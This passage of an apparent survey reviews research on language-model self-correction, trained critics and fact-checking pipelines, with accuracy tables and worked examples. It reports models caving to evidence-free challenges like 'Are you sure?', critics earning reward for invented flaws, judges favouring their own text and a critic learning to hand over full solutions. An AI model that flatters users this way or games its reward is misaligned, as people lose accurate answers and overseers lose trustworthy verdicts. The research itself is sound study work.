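| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, several facts | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, several facts | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

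The third column uses the design of two earlier studies that reported large gains. In those studies, the program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped revising as soon as they matched. This sets f to zero, so revision cannot lower the score. Outside an experiment, people use the model because they don't have the correct answers, so they can't apply this stopping rule.

Stopping at the correct answer also lets guessing raise accuracy. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so replacing each of GPT-3.5's wrong answers with a random untried option, up to twice, would fix half of its errors. That would bring accuracy to about 88%, compared with the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached.

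Without the correct answers, every score in the table fell. Some of the drops amount to only a few questions, because GPT-4 answered just 200 on each of the first two tests and 100 on the third. GPT-3.5's drop on everyday knowledge is much too large to be chance, but the prompt probably contributed to it, since the instruction to "find problems with your answer" implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues add that the wrong options on this test often look relevant, so a model prompted to find problems can easily switch to one of them.

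More neutral wording reduced the loss in accuracy for GPT-4 Turbo but did not produce a gain. When prompted to verify whether the answer was correct and explain why, the model answered one fewer question in 200 correctly on each of the first two tests after two rounds. With the same prompt, Llama 2 70B still lost about 20 points on both.

Scoring only the answers is a poor way to judge explanations, as one of the successful repairs shows. In the problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. She invites 16 people, and bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests twice and answered $18. When it reviewed this, it wrote that it had been wrong to say she needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, although the question gives that figure. It then multiplied 16 by 0.75 and reached the right answer, $24, despite having misidentified its mistake.

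Huang and colleagues also found that some apparent gains from revision came from a poor first prompt. In an earlier study, models had to write text using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt didn't clearly require all of them, and the feedback then pointed out the missing ones. When the researchers reran this with GPT-3.5, revision raised coverage of the words from 53.0% to 61.1%. After they put the requirement in the first prompt, the first attempt covered 81.8% of the words, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

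### "Are you sure?"

A challenge can change a model's answer without containing an argument. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran 67,640 short conversations with ten models of that time, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The model answered a question from one of seven tests, a simulated user challenged the answer, and the model kept or changed it. The researchers left out tests on which a model had barely beaten guessing. They report that models changed 46% of their answers on average and lost 17 points of accuracy, though the averages from their model-by-model results are slightly lower, at 44% and 16 points.

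The loss depended heavily on the wording of the challenge. It was 8.1 points after "Are you sure?" and 22.9 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?" When the user claimed that a teacher had called the answer wrong, the loss was 22.8 points, and when the user claimed to have a doctorate in linguistics, it was 17.9. None of these challenges contained any evidence about the question.

Every model changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so a change was some evidence that the first answer was wrong, but not enough to make the challenge useful. GPT-4's first answers were right 88.4% of the time on average. When challenged, it changed 10.4% of its right answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy fell by about 9.2 percentage points from the right answers and could rise by at most 3.5 from the wrong ones. The result is a net loss of at least 5.7 points, close to the 6.4 that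 Laban and colleagues measured.

### Holding on to an answer and overreacting to criticism

Models sometimes defend an answer against good objections and sometimes abandon one without a good reason. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) separated these two tendencies, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 12B. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then received advice that supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx".

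Gemma changed its initial answer in 13.1% of cases when that answer was visible to it and in 32.5% when the answer was hidden. With opposing advice, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Showing Gemma its initial answer also raised its confidence when the advice was blank, although it had received no new information.

On an easy task, finding the even number in a pair, the researchers showed the model a wrong answer as if it were its own. The model changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it was shown its real, correct answer, so it was not simply copying what it was shown. It still kept about a quarter of these obvious errors because they were presented as its own.

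To measure the overreaction, Kumaran and colleagues compared the model's change in confidence with the change that Bayes' theorem requires. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other option. Its confidence should become

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63,

so it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma reacted to opposing advice 2.58 times as strongly as it should have, on average. In this example, that would reduce its confidence to about 0.37, and it would switch. It gave supporting advice almost exactly the right weight, with a ratio of 1.10.

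When the adviser had 50% accuracy, Gemma still switched answers more often than not if its initial confidence was below 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the cut-offs were 92% and 96%. A reasoner following Bayes' theorem would switch only if its confidence was lower than the adviser's accuracy. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep their initial answers when these were visible. GPT-4o overreacted to opposing advice as well, but the researchers could not test o1-preview for this because they could not measure its confidence.

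These results complicate the advice to run a check in a fresh conversation. Hiding the first answer stops the model from defending it, but also makes the model more easily swayed by a critic. One way to deal with both problems is to present the two competing claims without saying which came from the model, which came from a critic or how reliable either source is. This remedy wasn't tested in the study, where advisers gave answers without reasons. A critic who gives reasons might have more influence, or might give the model something it can check.

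### Training and reasoning models

Training can reduce the accuracy a model loses when it is challenged. Laban and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on artificial conversations containing challenges, which cut this loss by 60%. Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves.

Reasoning models can correct some of their errors before anyone sees an answer, so a check may start from an answer that has already been corrected. In Tsui's tests, these models showed little or no blind spot for their own errors, and the one in *The Cost of Consensus* gained two points when it corrected itself without debate. This contrasts with the losses of 2023, but the gain is small and doesn't show how many right answers the revisions spoiled. A low spoiling rate matters more when a model starts out more accurate, because it has more right answers to spoil. A better model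 can therefore still be a worse candidate for routine revision.

Self-correction has worked better on social bias, where researchers can describe a good answer in the instruction. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, told small models not to rely on stereotypes. Mistral 7B's accuracy on questions about age rose from 58.6% to 87.0%, and to 99.3% when it also reasoned step by step. However, the questions were designed to lack the information needed to answer them, so the right answer was always that it is unknown. Greater caution could therefore raise a model's accuracy but not lower it.

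In the same study, the researchers asked models to name the group that a question stereotyped. After self-correction, Mistral 7B did this less well for four of the six kinds of bias it was tested on. They report similar results for a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Better answers after revision therefore don't prove that the model has recognised what was wrong.

None of these studies measured both how often a leading model of late 2026 corrects its wrong answers and how often it changes right answers to wrong ones. Anyone who plans to let such a model revise its explanations would have to measure both rates on questions like the ones it will be asked.

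### Answering check questions without seeing the draft

Some designs try to limit the damage by controlling what the model sees during revision. In Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, introduced, a model checks its draft in four steps:

1. It writes a draft.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the facts in it.
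3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft in the light of the answers.

For example, a draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton. The model generates a question about where she was born, answers "Chicago" and removes her from the list.

The researchers tested several versions of the third step. In the joint version, one prompt produces both the questions and the answers, so the model can see its draft and may repeat the draft's errors. The two-step version hides the draft while the model answers. The factored version also puts each question in a separate prompt, so one answer can't influence another. The last version adds a step that compares each answer with the draft and marks any inconsistency before the rewrite.

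The experiments used Llama 65B without outside sources. An automatic fact-checker rated 55.9% of the facts in draft short biographies as correct. The share rose to 60.8% with the joint version, 63.7% with the factored version and 71.4% with the added comparison. The last version also reduced the average number of facts per biography from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these figures suggests that each biography lost, on average, about half a correct fact and almost four incorrect ones.

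The trade-off was worse for lists of people by profession and birthplace. The two-step version reduced the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68 and the average number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38. Precision rose from 17% to 36%, but more than a third of the right names were lost. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this loss relatively small, which is reasonable for lists that were mostly wrong. With the same effects on a list of 1,000 names that was 90% right, the method would remove about 77 wrong names and 320 right ones.

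Revision can add correct answers as well as remove wrong ones. On 418 questions with several short answers each, the factored version found 46% of the correct answers, compared with 38% for the first draft, and a larger share of its answers was correct.

The form of the question matters too. On a harder set of lists, open questions led to a precision of 22%, compared with 19% for yes-or-no questions that asked the model to confirm a fact. In examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim whether it was true or false. To check the supposed recall of a power supply, it is therefore better to ask which products the manufacturer recalled last year than whether it recalled this one.

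Hiding the draft prevents the model from copying an error, but the model can still make the same error again. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method can confirm a wrong answer when it relies on the model's own knowledge, especially in specialised fields such as engineering. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested only stated facts. A list of factual questions could miss an objection to a step of reasoning, such as "a loose cable would look the same".

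### Revising the explanation but keeping the answer

A program can avoid turning right answers into wrong ones by keeping the answer fixed while the model revises its explanation. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Wang and Atanasova, 2025) uses this approach to make explanations more faithful. The model answers, explains its answer, and then rewrites the explanation in response to feedback, for up to three rounds.

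They compared two kinds of feedback. In one, the model criticises its own explanation in ordinary sentences. In the other, the program gives the model the five words in the question that seem to have influenced the answer most. The program finds these words by asking the model, by reading the model's attention weights (which indicate how strongly it draws on each word) or by calculating how much each word contributes to the answer.

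To test an explanation, the researchers inserted an adjective or adverb into the question. If the answer changed and the new explanation didn't mention the inserted word, they counted the explanation as unfaithful. For example, suppose a model's diagnosis changes from the power supply to the cable when "the computer is dark" becomes "the old computer is dark". The new explanation would count as unfaithful if it didn't mention the computer's age.

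The tests used four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of 1,000 questions about common sense and logical relations between sentences. On average, 54.81% of the first explanations were unfaithful. Criticism written in sentences lowered this to 47.58%. Feedback with important words lowered it to 37.23% when the model chose the words, which was the simplest method, and to 36.02% when the program took them from the model's attention weights.

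The measure favours this kind of feedback, though. An explanation passes if it contains the inserted word, whatever it says about that word, so an explanation that repeated the whole question would always pass. Wang and Atanasova found that explanations became longer as their scores improved. Length can't account for the whole gain, because criticism written in sentences produced much longer explanations but improved scores less. A comparison with feedback that lists five random words would show how much of the gain comes from choosing the right words.

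A more faithful explanation can also be a worse argument. If the model attributed the fault to the power supply because the user's friend suspected it, a faithful explanation would include that reason. This wouldn't strengthen the diagnosis, but it would show the reader that the diagnosis has little support. A program that then tests the explanation against rival explanations can challenge the model's actual reason.

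### Comparing claims across several attempts

A program can also revise an answer only when it has found a specific claim to correct. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Voting*, published such a method in October 2026, for questions with a single correct answer. It works as follows:

1. The model writes three chains of thought, and a vote over their answers sets the default. In a tie, the earliest answer wins.
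2. The model turns each chain into a graph of quoted claims, with links from each claim to the ones it supports.
3. It matches claims about the same point and picks out those that conflict.
4. A second, larger model, the verifier, works out the disputed point for itself and compares both claims with its result. It sees the question and the two claims with some context, but not the final answers or the vote.
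5. The verifier can find that one claim is right and the other wrong, that both are wrong, that they mean the same thing, or that it can't tell.
6. If it refutes a claim on which the default answer depends, and the evidence favours one other answer, the first model solves the problem again with this evidence. In all other cases the program returns the default answer.

When the verifier can't establish either claim, it abstains, but the program still gives the user the majority answer without indicating that the dispute between the claims is unresolved. A developer who uses the method to check explanations should have it report the dispute as well.

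In one test problem, 30 bees leave a hive, 15 return, 60 more leave, and then all the bees still outside come back. The three chains gave 90, 15 and 75 for the final return, so the tie-break selected 90, which did not subtract the 15 bees that had already returned. The verifier refuted that step, and the new solution gave the correct answer, 75. In a logic puzzle, two of the three chains correctly labeled a conclusion false, while the third labeled it uncertain because no premise addressed it directly. The verifier did not recognize that the premises together rule the conclusion out, and the program replaced the correct answer with a wrong one.

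The full test had 4,868 questions on medicine, mathematics and logic. The rates in the table show that the method is careful, but it repairs very few errors. The last row applies the break-even formula to these rates.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers repaired | 63 | 38 |
| Right answers spoiled | 29 | 7 |
| Share of wrong answers repaired | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| Share of right answers spoiled | 0.8% | 0.2% |
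| Initial accuracy at which gains and losses balance | 86% | 92% |

The break-even figures are only a rough guide because the rates vary with the subject. On school mathematics, Qwen started at 91.9% accuracy and still ended with five more correct answers. Average accuracy over the five tests rose by 0.65 points for Qwen and 0.41 for Llama.

The method can only act when the chains disagree, so, like self-consistency, it does not challenge a misconception that appears in every chain. For 864 of Qwen's 1,306 wrong default answers, none of the three chains had reached the right answer, and the program repaired three of these.

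It is less clear which parts of the design matter. On a sample of 160 questions, the vote got 116 right and the full method got 118. The method got 117 without the graphs, and 119 when it was also allowed to correct claims that the default answer didn't depend on. The verifier has about 30 billion parameters, four times as many as the models it corrects, so some of the gain may come from consulting a larger model.

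Having the model solve the problem again seemed to help. Liu and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the program had instead switched directly to the answer that the verifier's evidence favoured. For Qwen, switching directly would have repaired 85 answers and spoiled 54, whereas solving the problem again repaired 63 and spoiled 29. The new solution acts as a second check on the verifier, so this step is worth considering wherever a wrong correction does more harm than a missed one.

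## Separate critics and outside evidence

When a model checks its own explanation, it relies on the same knowledge it used to write the explanation. A separate critic may do better if it was trained to find faults, has different knowledge, or can look things up.

### Critics trained on human judgements

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries by imitating human-written criticisms. One flawed summary set a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the kingdom was in a video game. People who could see the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who couldn't. In summaries that people had written to mislead, readers with this help found the planted flaw 50% more often.

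Saunders and colleagues also trained the models to classify summaries as flawed or flawless. They found no clear sign that the gap between the models' criticisms and these classifications narrowed in larger models, and concluded that even large models may detect flaws that their criticisms omit. The models had to write a criticism even of a perfect summary, so a separate score is needed to determine when to ask for one.

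In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticize computer code. Ordinary code makes poor training data for a critic, because much of it has no serious bug and the people rating a criticism may not know whether it is right. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

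Contractors then rated several criticisms of the altered code, and a second model learned to predict their ratings. Finally, the researchers trained CriticGPT with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they receive a higher score, or reward. The reward was the predicted rating.

On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's criticisms to those of other contractors in 63% of cases. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues note that these critics wrote fewer comments than the models and sometimes did not know the software libraries involved, so better reviewers might have beaten the models.

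Longer criticisms caught more of the real bugs but also contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints. To control this, the program generates 28 samples for each piece of code and selects the criticism with the highest value of

r + k × n,

where r is the predicted rating, n is the number of passages criticised and k sets how much length counts. Suppose one criticism has two comments and a rating of 1.0, and another has five comments and a rating of 0.4. With k = 0.1 they score 1.2 and 0.9, so the short one wins. With k = 0.3 they score 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one wins. A high k may suit a person who can dismiss a false alarm, while a program that rewrites whatever the critic flags needs a low one.

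In OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. The contractors and the model together caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer. A second reviewer preferred these teams' criticisms to an unaided person's more than 60% of the time.

CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, mostly in tasks other than code. That count doesn't measure how often it criticised answers that had no errors. Most of its training examples contained a bug, which may have biased it towards reporting one.

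### A small critic that explains its verdict

FaithLens (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a critic model with 8 billion parameters, built to detect unsupported claims. It takes a document and a claim, then generates an explanation and a verdict on whether the document supports the claim. The paper counts a claim as hallucinated if it contradicts the document, misinterprets it or cannot be verified from it.

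They started from 52,000 public examples with known labels and had DeepSeek-V3.2 write an explanation and verdict for each. Three filters then reduced the set to 28,000:

- The verdict had to match the known label.
- The explanation had to make the correct label more probable to the small model they were about to train, Llama 3.1 8B.
- The example had to help that model on at least half of a varied set of test cases when placed in the prompt.

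The small model first learned to imitate the remaining examples. It was then trained with reinforcement learning. Each output received one point for a correct verdict, one for the right format and one if a novice model reached the correct verdict after reading the explanation. The novice was an untrained copy of Llama 3.1 8B, which was also given the document and the claim.

Si and colleagues tested the result on twelve datasets, including summaries, answers based on retrieved documents and claims that combine several facts. The first column below is macro-F1 averaged over the datasets, and the second is GPT-4.1's average rating of the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness.

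| Version | Macro-F1 | Explanation rating |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| Without the novice's reward | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| Without the three filters | 81.2 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 56.3 | 71.9 |

GPT-5.2, a much larger model, scored 86.1. FaithLens beat it on four datasets, lost on seven and tied on one, so the two were about equally accurate. But checking 1,200 examples cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. Stronger general models have appeared since, but a small critic could still be useful where a program has to check every claim.

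The explanation ratings cover only cases where the verdict was right. A critic that wrongly flags a claim must still give a reason, and such reasons are the most likely to contain invented faults. The table therefore leaves out the explanations that would be most useful for judging whether FaithLens invents faults.

The novice's reward doesn't prevent invented faults either. Suppose a document reports that a drug reduced pain in adults, and the claim is that it reduced pain in children. The correct objection is that the document covers only adults. But a false explanation, such as that the document reports no reduction in pain, could lead the novice to the same correct verdict and earn the same point.

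### Rewarding critics for real faults

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes this loophole in a critic that grades mathematical proofs. During training, the critic could receive the full reward for giving a flawed proof the right grade even if the flaws it listed did not exist. The paper adds a second critic, a meta-verifier, that checks whether each listed flaw is real and whether the flaws justify the grade. The first critic's reward depends partly on this check. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the same idea to critics of images.

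A program can also use a meta-verifier after training, by passing it each objection separately and discarding those that score below a threshold. *CAPE* (2025) reports that critics invented faults 19% of the time without this step and 4% with it. These figures come from the preprint itself, and they don't show how many valid objections this step discarded. If the meta-verifier makes the same mistakes as the critic, it will approve some invented faults.

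Many critics are still trained on verdicts alone. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to spot statements that misreport a table. The model first imitates a stronger critic, then receives a reward for each correct yes-or-no verdict. The loophole matters less here because a reader can check the statement against the table.

*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, an October 2026 paper, uses the final result as the reward instead. Its training method, Caddle, has a critic comment while another model with fixed weights works on a task, and rewards the critic if that model succeeds. A Qwen3-4B critic raised Qwen3-4B's success rate on MuSiQue's multi-step questions by 25.31 percentage points. The critic also helped models it had not trained with, including the much larger Kimi K3.

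Rewarding a critic for the other model's success is imperfect because, on tasks that a model can solve in one pass, the critic can learn to write out a complete solution for the other model to copy. A developer would then see accuracy rise without learning whether the critic had found an error in the original reasoning. *ReCrit* (2026) instead trains a model on how its answer changes after criticism. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B's revised answers from 38.15% to 51.49%, compared with 41.71% for the best competing training method.

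A critic can be accurate enough to warn people but too inaccurate to train another model. In one *RLVP* (2026) experiment, a critic caught every violation of a rule but wrongly flagged about 6% of acceptable behaviour. Using the critic as a training reward had no effect, while a fixed rule that rewarded the same behaviour worked in every run. Freezing the critic did not help, so *RLVP* attributes the failure to the false alarms. The critic helped diagnose failures after the fact when no simple rule could define them, but training on its verdicts still failed.

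### Critics that share the generator's errors

A critic's score on a test set may overstate how many errors it will catch in a particular model's explanations. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake. They used answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard.

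When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Some of this agreement probably reflects the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Whatever the cause, a critic that makes the same error as the model it is checking will miss it.

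Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on errors more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. Using a critic from another company therefore only partly addresses the problem of shared errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

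They then used some of the models as judges, which marked another model's answer correct if it matched their own. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly models from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers wrong whenever their own answers were wrong.

Researchers have also found self-preference, in which a model judge favours text it wrote itself. Kim and colleagues cite two 2024 papers on this, by Panickssery and colleagues and Wataoka and colleagues. Hiding the author's name may not prevent self-preference if the judge responds to familiar wording. A judge can also favour its own text because it makes the same factual error, in which case it will approve the false claim in any style. A developer can test for a preference for wording by rewriting the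 explanation in another style, but detecting a shared error requires an independent source for the fact.

Suppose a generator has made 100 errors, and a critic catches 80% of errors on a standard test. If the critic's mistakes are unrelated to the generator's, it should catch about 80 of the errors. But if half of the errors come from false beliefs that the critic shares, it catches none of those and 80% of the rest, or about 40 in total.

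| | Independent critic | Critic that shares half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors it cannot recognise | 0 | 50 |
| Other errors | 100 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 40 |
| Errors left | 20 | 60 |
| Errors left after a second critic of the same kind | 4 | 52 |

The second critic catches 40% of the errors despite its test score of 80%. An independent critic that scored only 60% on the test would catch 60 errors and be the better choice. Adding a second critic with the same false beliefs barely helps, because 50 of the remaining errors are invisible to both. (The last row assumes that the two critics miss the other errors independently.)

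A test set with inserted errors will usually hide this problem, because those aren't mistakes the generator made on its own. A better test would use the generator's real mistakes and record whether the critic makes each one too when asked the question directly.

### Retrieving reports for each part of a claim

Outside documents can correct an error that every model shares. G-Defense, a system for checking news claims, combines them with rival explanations. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM*, designed it for recent news, when fact-checkers have not yet published a verdict and the available reports may be wrong. It works as follows:

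1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into sub-claims and lists which ones depend on others.
2. For each sub-claim, a search selects the five sentences from the reports that are closest to it in meaning.
3. GPT-3.5 writes one explanation of why the sub-claim is true and another of why it is false, using those sentences.
4. A smaller model, Flan-T5-large, reads all of this along with a description of the links and predicts a verdict on the whole claim. Wang and colleagues trained it on claims with known verdicts.
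5. GPT-3.5 assigns a verdict to each sub-claim, removes the explanations that disagree with these verdicts and writes a summary.

One of the paper's examples is a false claim on the Chinese social network Weibo about radioactive water and salt. Its sub-claims include that the water will spread widely, that it contains persistent radioactive substances, that this affects sea salt, and that sea salt is the only source of salt. The third sub-claim depends on the first two. L-Defense, an earlier version of the system, examined the whole claim at once, and its only counterpoint was that salt has other sources.

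Steps 3 and 4 depend on the true side usually having better evidence and a more informative explanation. Sometimes GPT-3.5 could not argue for the false side. When asked to support the sub-claim that the 22nd Amendment was meant to stop Franklin Roosevelt's re-election, it instead wrote that the amendment set a limit for all future presidents. Such failures give the classifier a clue. It would lose that clue if a stronger model could argue convincingly for the false side, as Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy suggested one might.

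The tests used two collections of claims, along with reports from before the official fact-check of each claim. RAWFC has 2,012 claims from Snopes, rated false, half true or true. LIAR-RAW has 12,590 claims from PolitiFact, with six possible verdicts. The scores are macro-F1.

| Method | RAWFC | LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, claim only | 44.43 | 25.11 |
| GPT-3.5, claim and all reports | 39.31 | 21.90 |
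| L-Defense with GPT-3.5 | 61.20 | 30.53 |
| L-Defense with Llama 2 | 60.12 | 31.40 |
| G-Defense, average of three runs | 64.31 | 31.55 |

Giving GPT-3.5 all the reports lowered its score on both collections. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise and bias in the unprocessed reports. Outside evidence therefore doesn't automatically help, and a program has to select it and compare the claims in it.

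G-Defense beats the better version of L-Defense by 3.1 points on RAWFC and 0.15 on LIAR-RAW. The RAWFC test set has only about 200 claims, so 3.1 points corresponds to roughly six of them. Wang and colleagues report highly significant differences, but they calculated significance from repeated training runs on the same test claims. Their test shows that the gain doesn't depend on a lucky run, but not that it would hold for other claims.

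They also removed one component at a time. The full system's scores here are slightly higher than its averages above.

| Version | RAWFC | LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 65.65 | 32.09 |
| No links between sub-claims | 63.40 | 30.60 |
| No sub-claims | 56.10 | 28.52 |
| One explanation instead of two | 55.94 | 29.46 |
| No retrieved evidence | 55.76 | 29.30 |
| GPT-3.5 in place of the trained classifier | 47.68 | 19.45 |

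On these figures, writing an explanation for each side matters about as much as retrieving evidence. This is some of the best support for generating rival explanations when a program also has documents to base them on. But the trained classifier matters more. Given the same sub-claims and explanations, GPT-3.5 scored 18 points lower on RAWFC, so most users could not get these results by prompting a general model of that generation.

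The benefit of splitting claims is less certain than it appears from the table. L-Defense, which also examines whole claims and writes an explanation for each side, scored 61.20 on RAWFC, five points above G-Defense without sub-claims. L-Defense selects evidence differently and uses another classifier, so a better design for whole claims could recover about half of the loss from not splitting them. The links between sub-claims may add little, since the version without links scored within a point of G-Defense's three-run average on RAWFC.

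FaithLens improved only from 86.4 to 86.6 when GPT-4.1 split its claims. One likely reason for the difference is that FaithLens already has the relevant document, whereas G-Defense uses each sub-claim to search for evidence. If a program split "The computer is dead because its recalled power supply failed," it would search for the recall separately. A search on the whole sentence might return only general advice about dead computers.

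In the last step of G-Defense, GPT-3.5 judges the sub-claims after it receives the predicted verdict on the whole claim, so a wrong verdict can influence the explanations that the user reads. The program also removes the explanations on the losing side, which might have helped the user notice the mistake. It would be safer to have GPT-3.5 judge the sub-claims before it receives the overall verdict, and to keep the losing explanations available.

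### Separating lucky guesses from knowledge

G-Defense retrieves evidence for every claim. A program could make fewer retrievals by looking for evidence only when the answer depends on something the model has not checked. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) tested such a rule on Qwen3-32B, an open model, using small artificial tables.

Each table lists five candidates and is missing one relevant entry. The model must determine whether exactly one candidate qualifies. Under the prompt's instructions, a missing entry is unknown rather than false, the model may not make assumptions, and it can look up the entry with one tool call. If the evidence doesn't establish a single candidate, the correct answer is "not established".

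Bronder gave every table two hidden versions. The missing entry makes the model's candidate the only one that qualifies in one version but not in the other. The versions look identical until the model looks up the entry, so a model that answers without checking is right in one and wrong in the other, even though its answer is equally unsupported in both.

The same design applies to the computer that won't start. In the first case, the only fault is a failed power supply, and in the second it is a loose cable. The user gives the same report in both, so a model that diagnoses a failed power supply without asking about the cable is right in the first case only by luck, and a test that scored only the diagnosis would count that as a success.

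The checking program tries every possible value for the missing entry and works out the correct answer for each, so this step does not require the entry's actual value. If the answers differ and the model has named a candidate without looking up the entry, the program fetches the entry and prompts the model to answer again.

The missing entry mattered in 64 cases. The model looked it up in 41 of them, answered "not established" in two, and named a candidate without support in the other 21. Ten of those 21 answers were wrong and eleven were right by luck. After the program fetched the evidence, the model corrected all ten wrong answers and kept all eleven right ones. Correct answers rose from 54 to 64, and supported answers from 43 to 64.

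A second experiment separated the effect of the evidence from the effect of a second chance to answer. In 512 first responses, the model made 33 unsupported claims. Bronder restored the exact conversation at each claim and continued it in three ways. The model withdrew all 33 claims when given evidence against them and kept all 33 when given evidence for them. A reply of the same length and format that contained no information changed none of them.

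Laban and colleagues found that models often changed their answers when simulated users expressed doubt or disagreement without giving evidence. Bronder's uninformative reply expressed neither doubt nor disagreement. The contrast suggests that a program should return the evidence in neutral wording, without telling the model that its answer is wrong, though no experiment here compared the two kinds of reply directly.

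The study is small and its tasks are artificial. The repair worked in all 33 cases, but by Bronder's one-sided 95% bound, the true repair rate in this setup could be as low as about 91%. Gemma 4 31B looked up the entry in all 512 of its responses, so it never made the error and the experiment could not test the repair on it. Of the 31 prompts that led Qwen to make an unsupported claim, 29 did so in only one of two attempts, so the failure depended heavily on chance.

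All the successful corrections also changed a named candidate to "not established". Bronder didn't test whether evidence would make an overly cautious model commit to an answer. The study doesn't show how often the rule would trigger requests for unnecessary evidence in ordinary use, because Bronder deliberately supplied redundant evidence in 30 of the 32 control cases.

These tables leave out the hardest part of a real diagnosis, which is identifying what is unknown. They mark the unknown entry and allow only a few values for it, so a program can calculate whether the entry matters. A model diagnosing a dead computer isn't given a list of unknown facts. Generating rival explanations, such as the loose cable, is one way to make such a list.

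### When sources are wrong, missing or in conflict

In Bronder's experiment, the fetched entry was always correct. FaithLens makes a similar assumption, because it judges a claim only against the document it receives. If a web page reports a recall that never happened, a claim that repeats the page still counts as supported under FaithLens's definition. That verdict is useful for checking whether a summary matches its source, but it doesn't establish that the recall happened.

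G-Defense selects the sentences closest in meaning to the sub-claim, so it may favour a sentence that merely restates a rumour over one that refutes it with new facts. Its comparison of explanations could also fail if a hoax contains many invented details and the denial is a single line. A second search for a rival claim, such as "power supply never recalled", could reduce the first problem, but neither search establishes which source is reliable.

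Missing evidence is informative only if the search would probably have found it. Suppose a recall is as likely as not beforehand, and a search finds nothing. If s is the chance that the search would find a real recall, and the search never reports a false one, then

P(recall | nothing found) = (1 − s) / [(1 − s) + 1].

If the manufacturer's official list contains 95% of its recalls, s is 0.95 and the probability falls from 50% to about 5%. If a general web search would find only 30% of them, it falls to about 41%. Finding no recall on the official list is therefore a good reason to reject the claim, while finding none in a web search justifies little more than marking it as unsupported.

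A program needs separate verdicts for claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that lack evidence. FaithLens gives both the same label, whether the document contradicts a claim or doesn't mention it. G-Defense has no label for insufficient evidence, so it must predict some degree of truth even when the reports contain nothing useful. "Half true" describes a claim with a true part and a false part, not one that lacks evidence.

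When sources conflict, counting them can mislead because several may repeat the same error, as critics can. Five pages that copied one forum post should count as one source. If those pages mention a recall that isn't on the manufacturer's list, the program should trace them to the original post and check whether the list is up to date. If it can't determine which is right, it should tell the user that the sources conflict and leave the recall out of the reasons for the diagnosis.

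## Showing people the arguments on both sides

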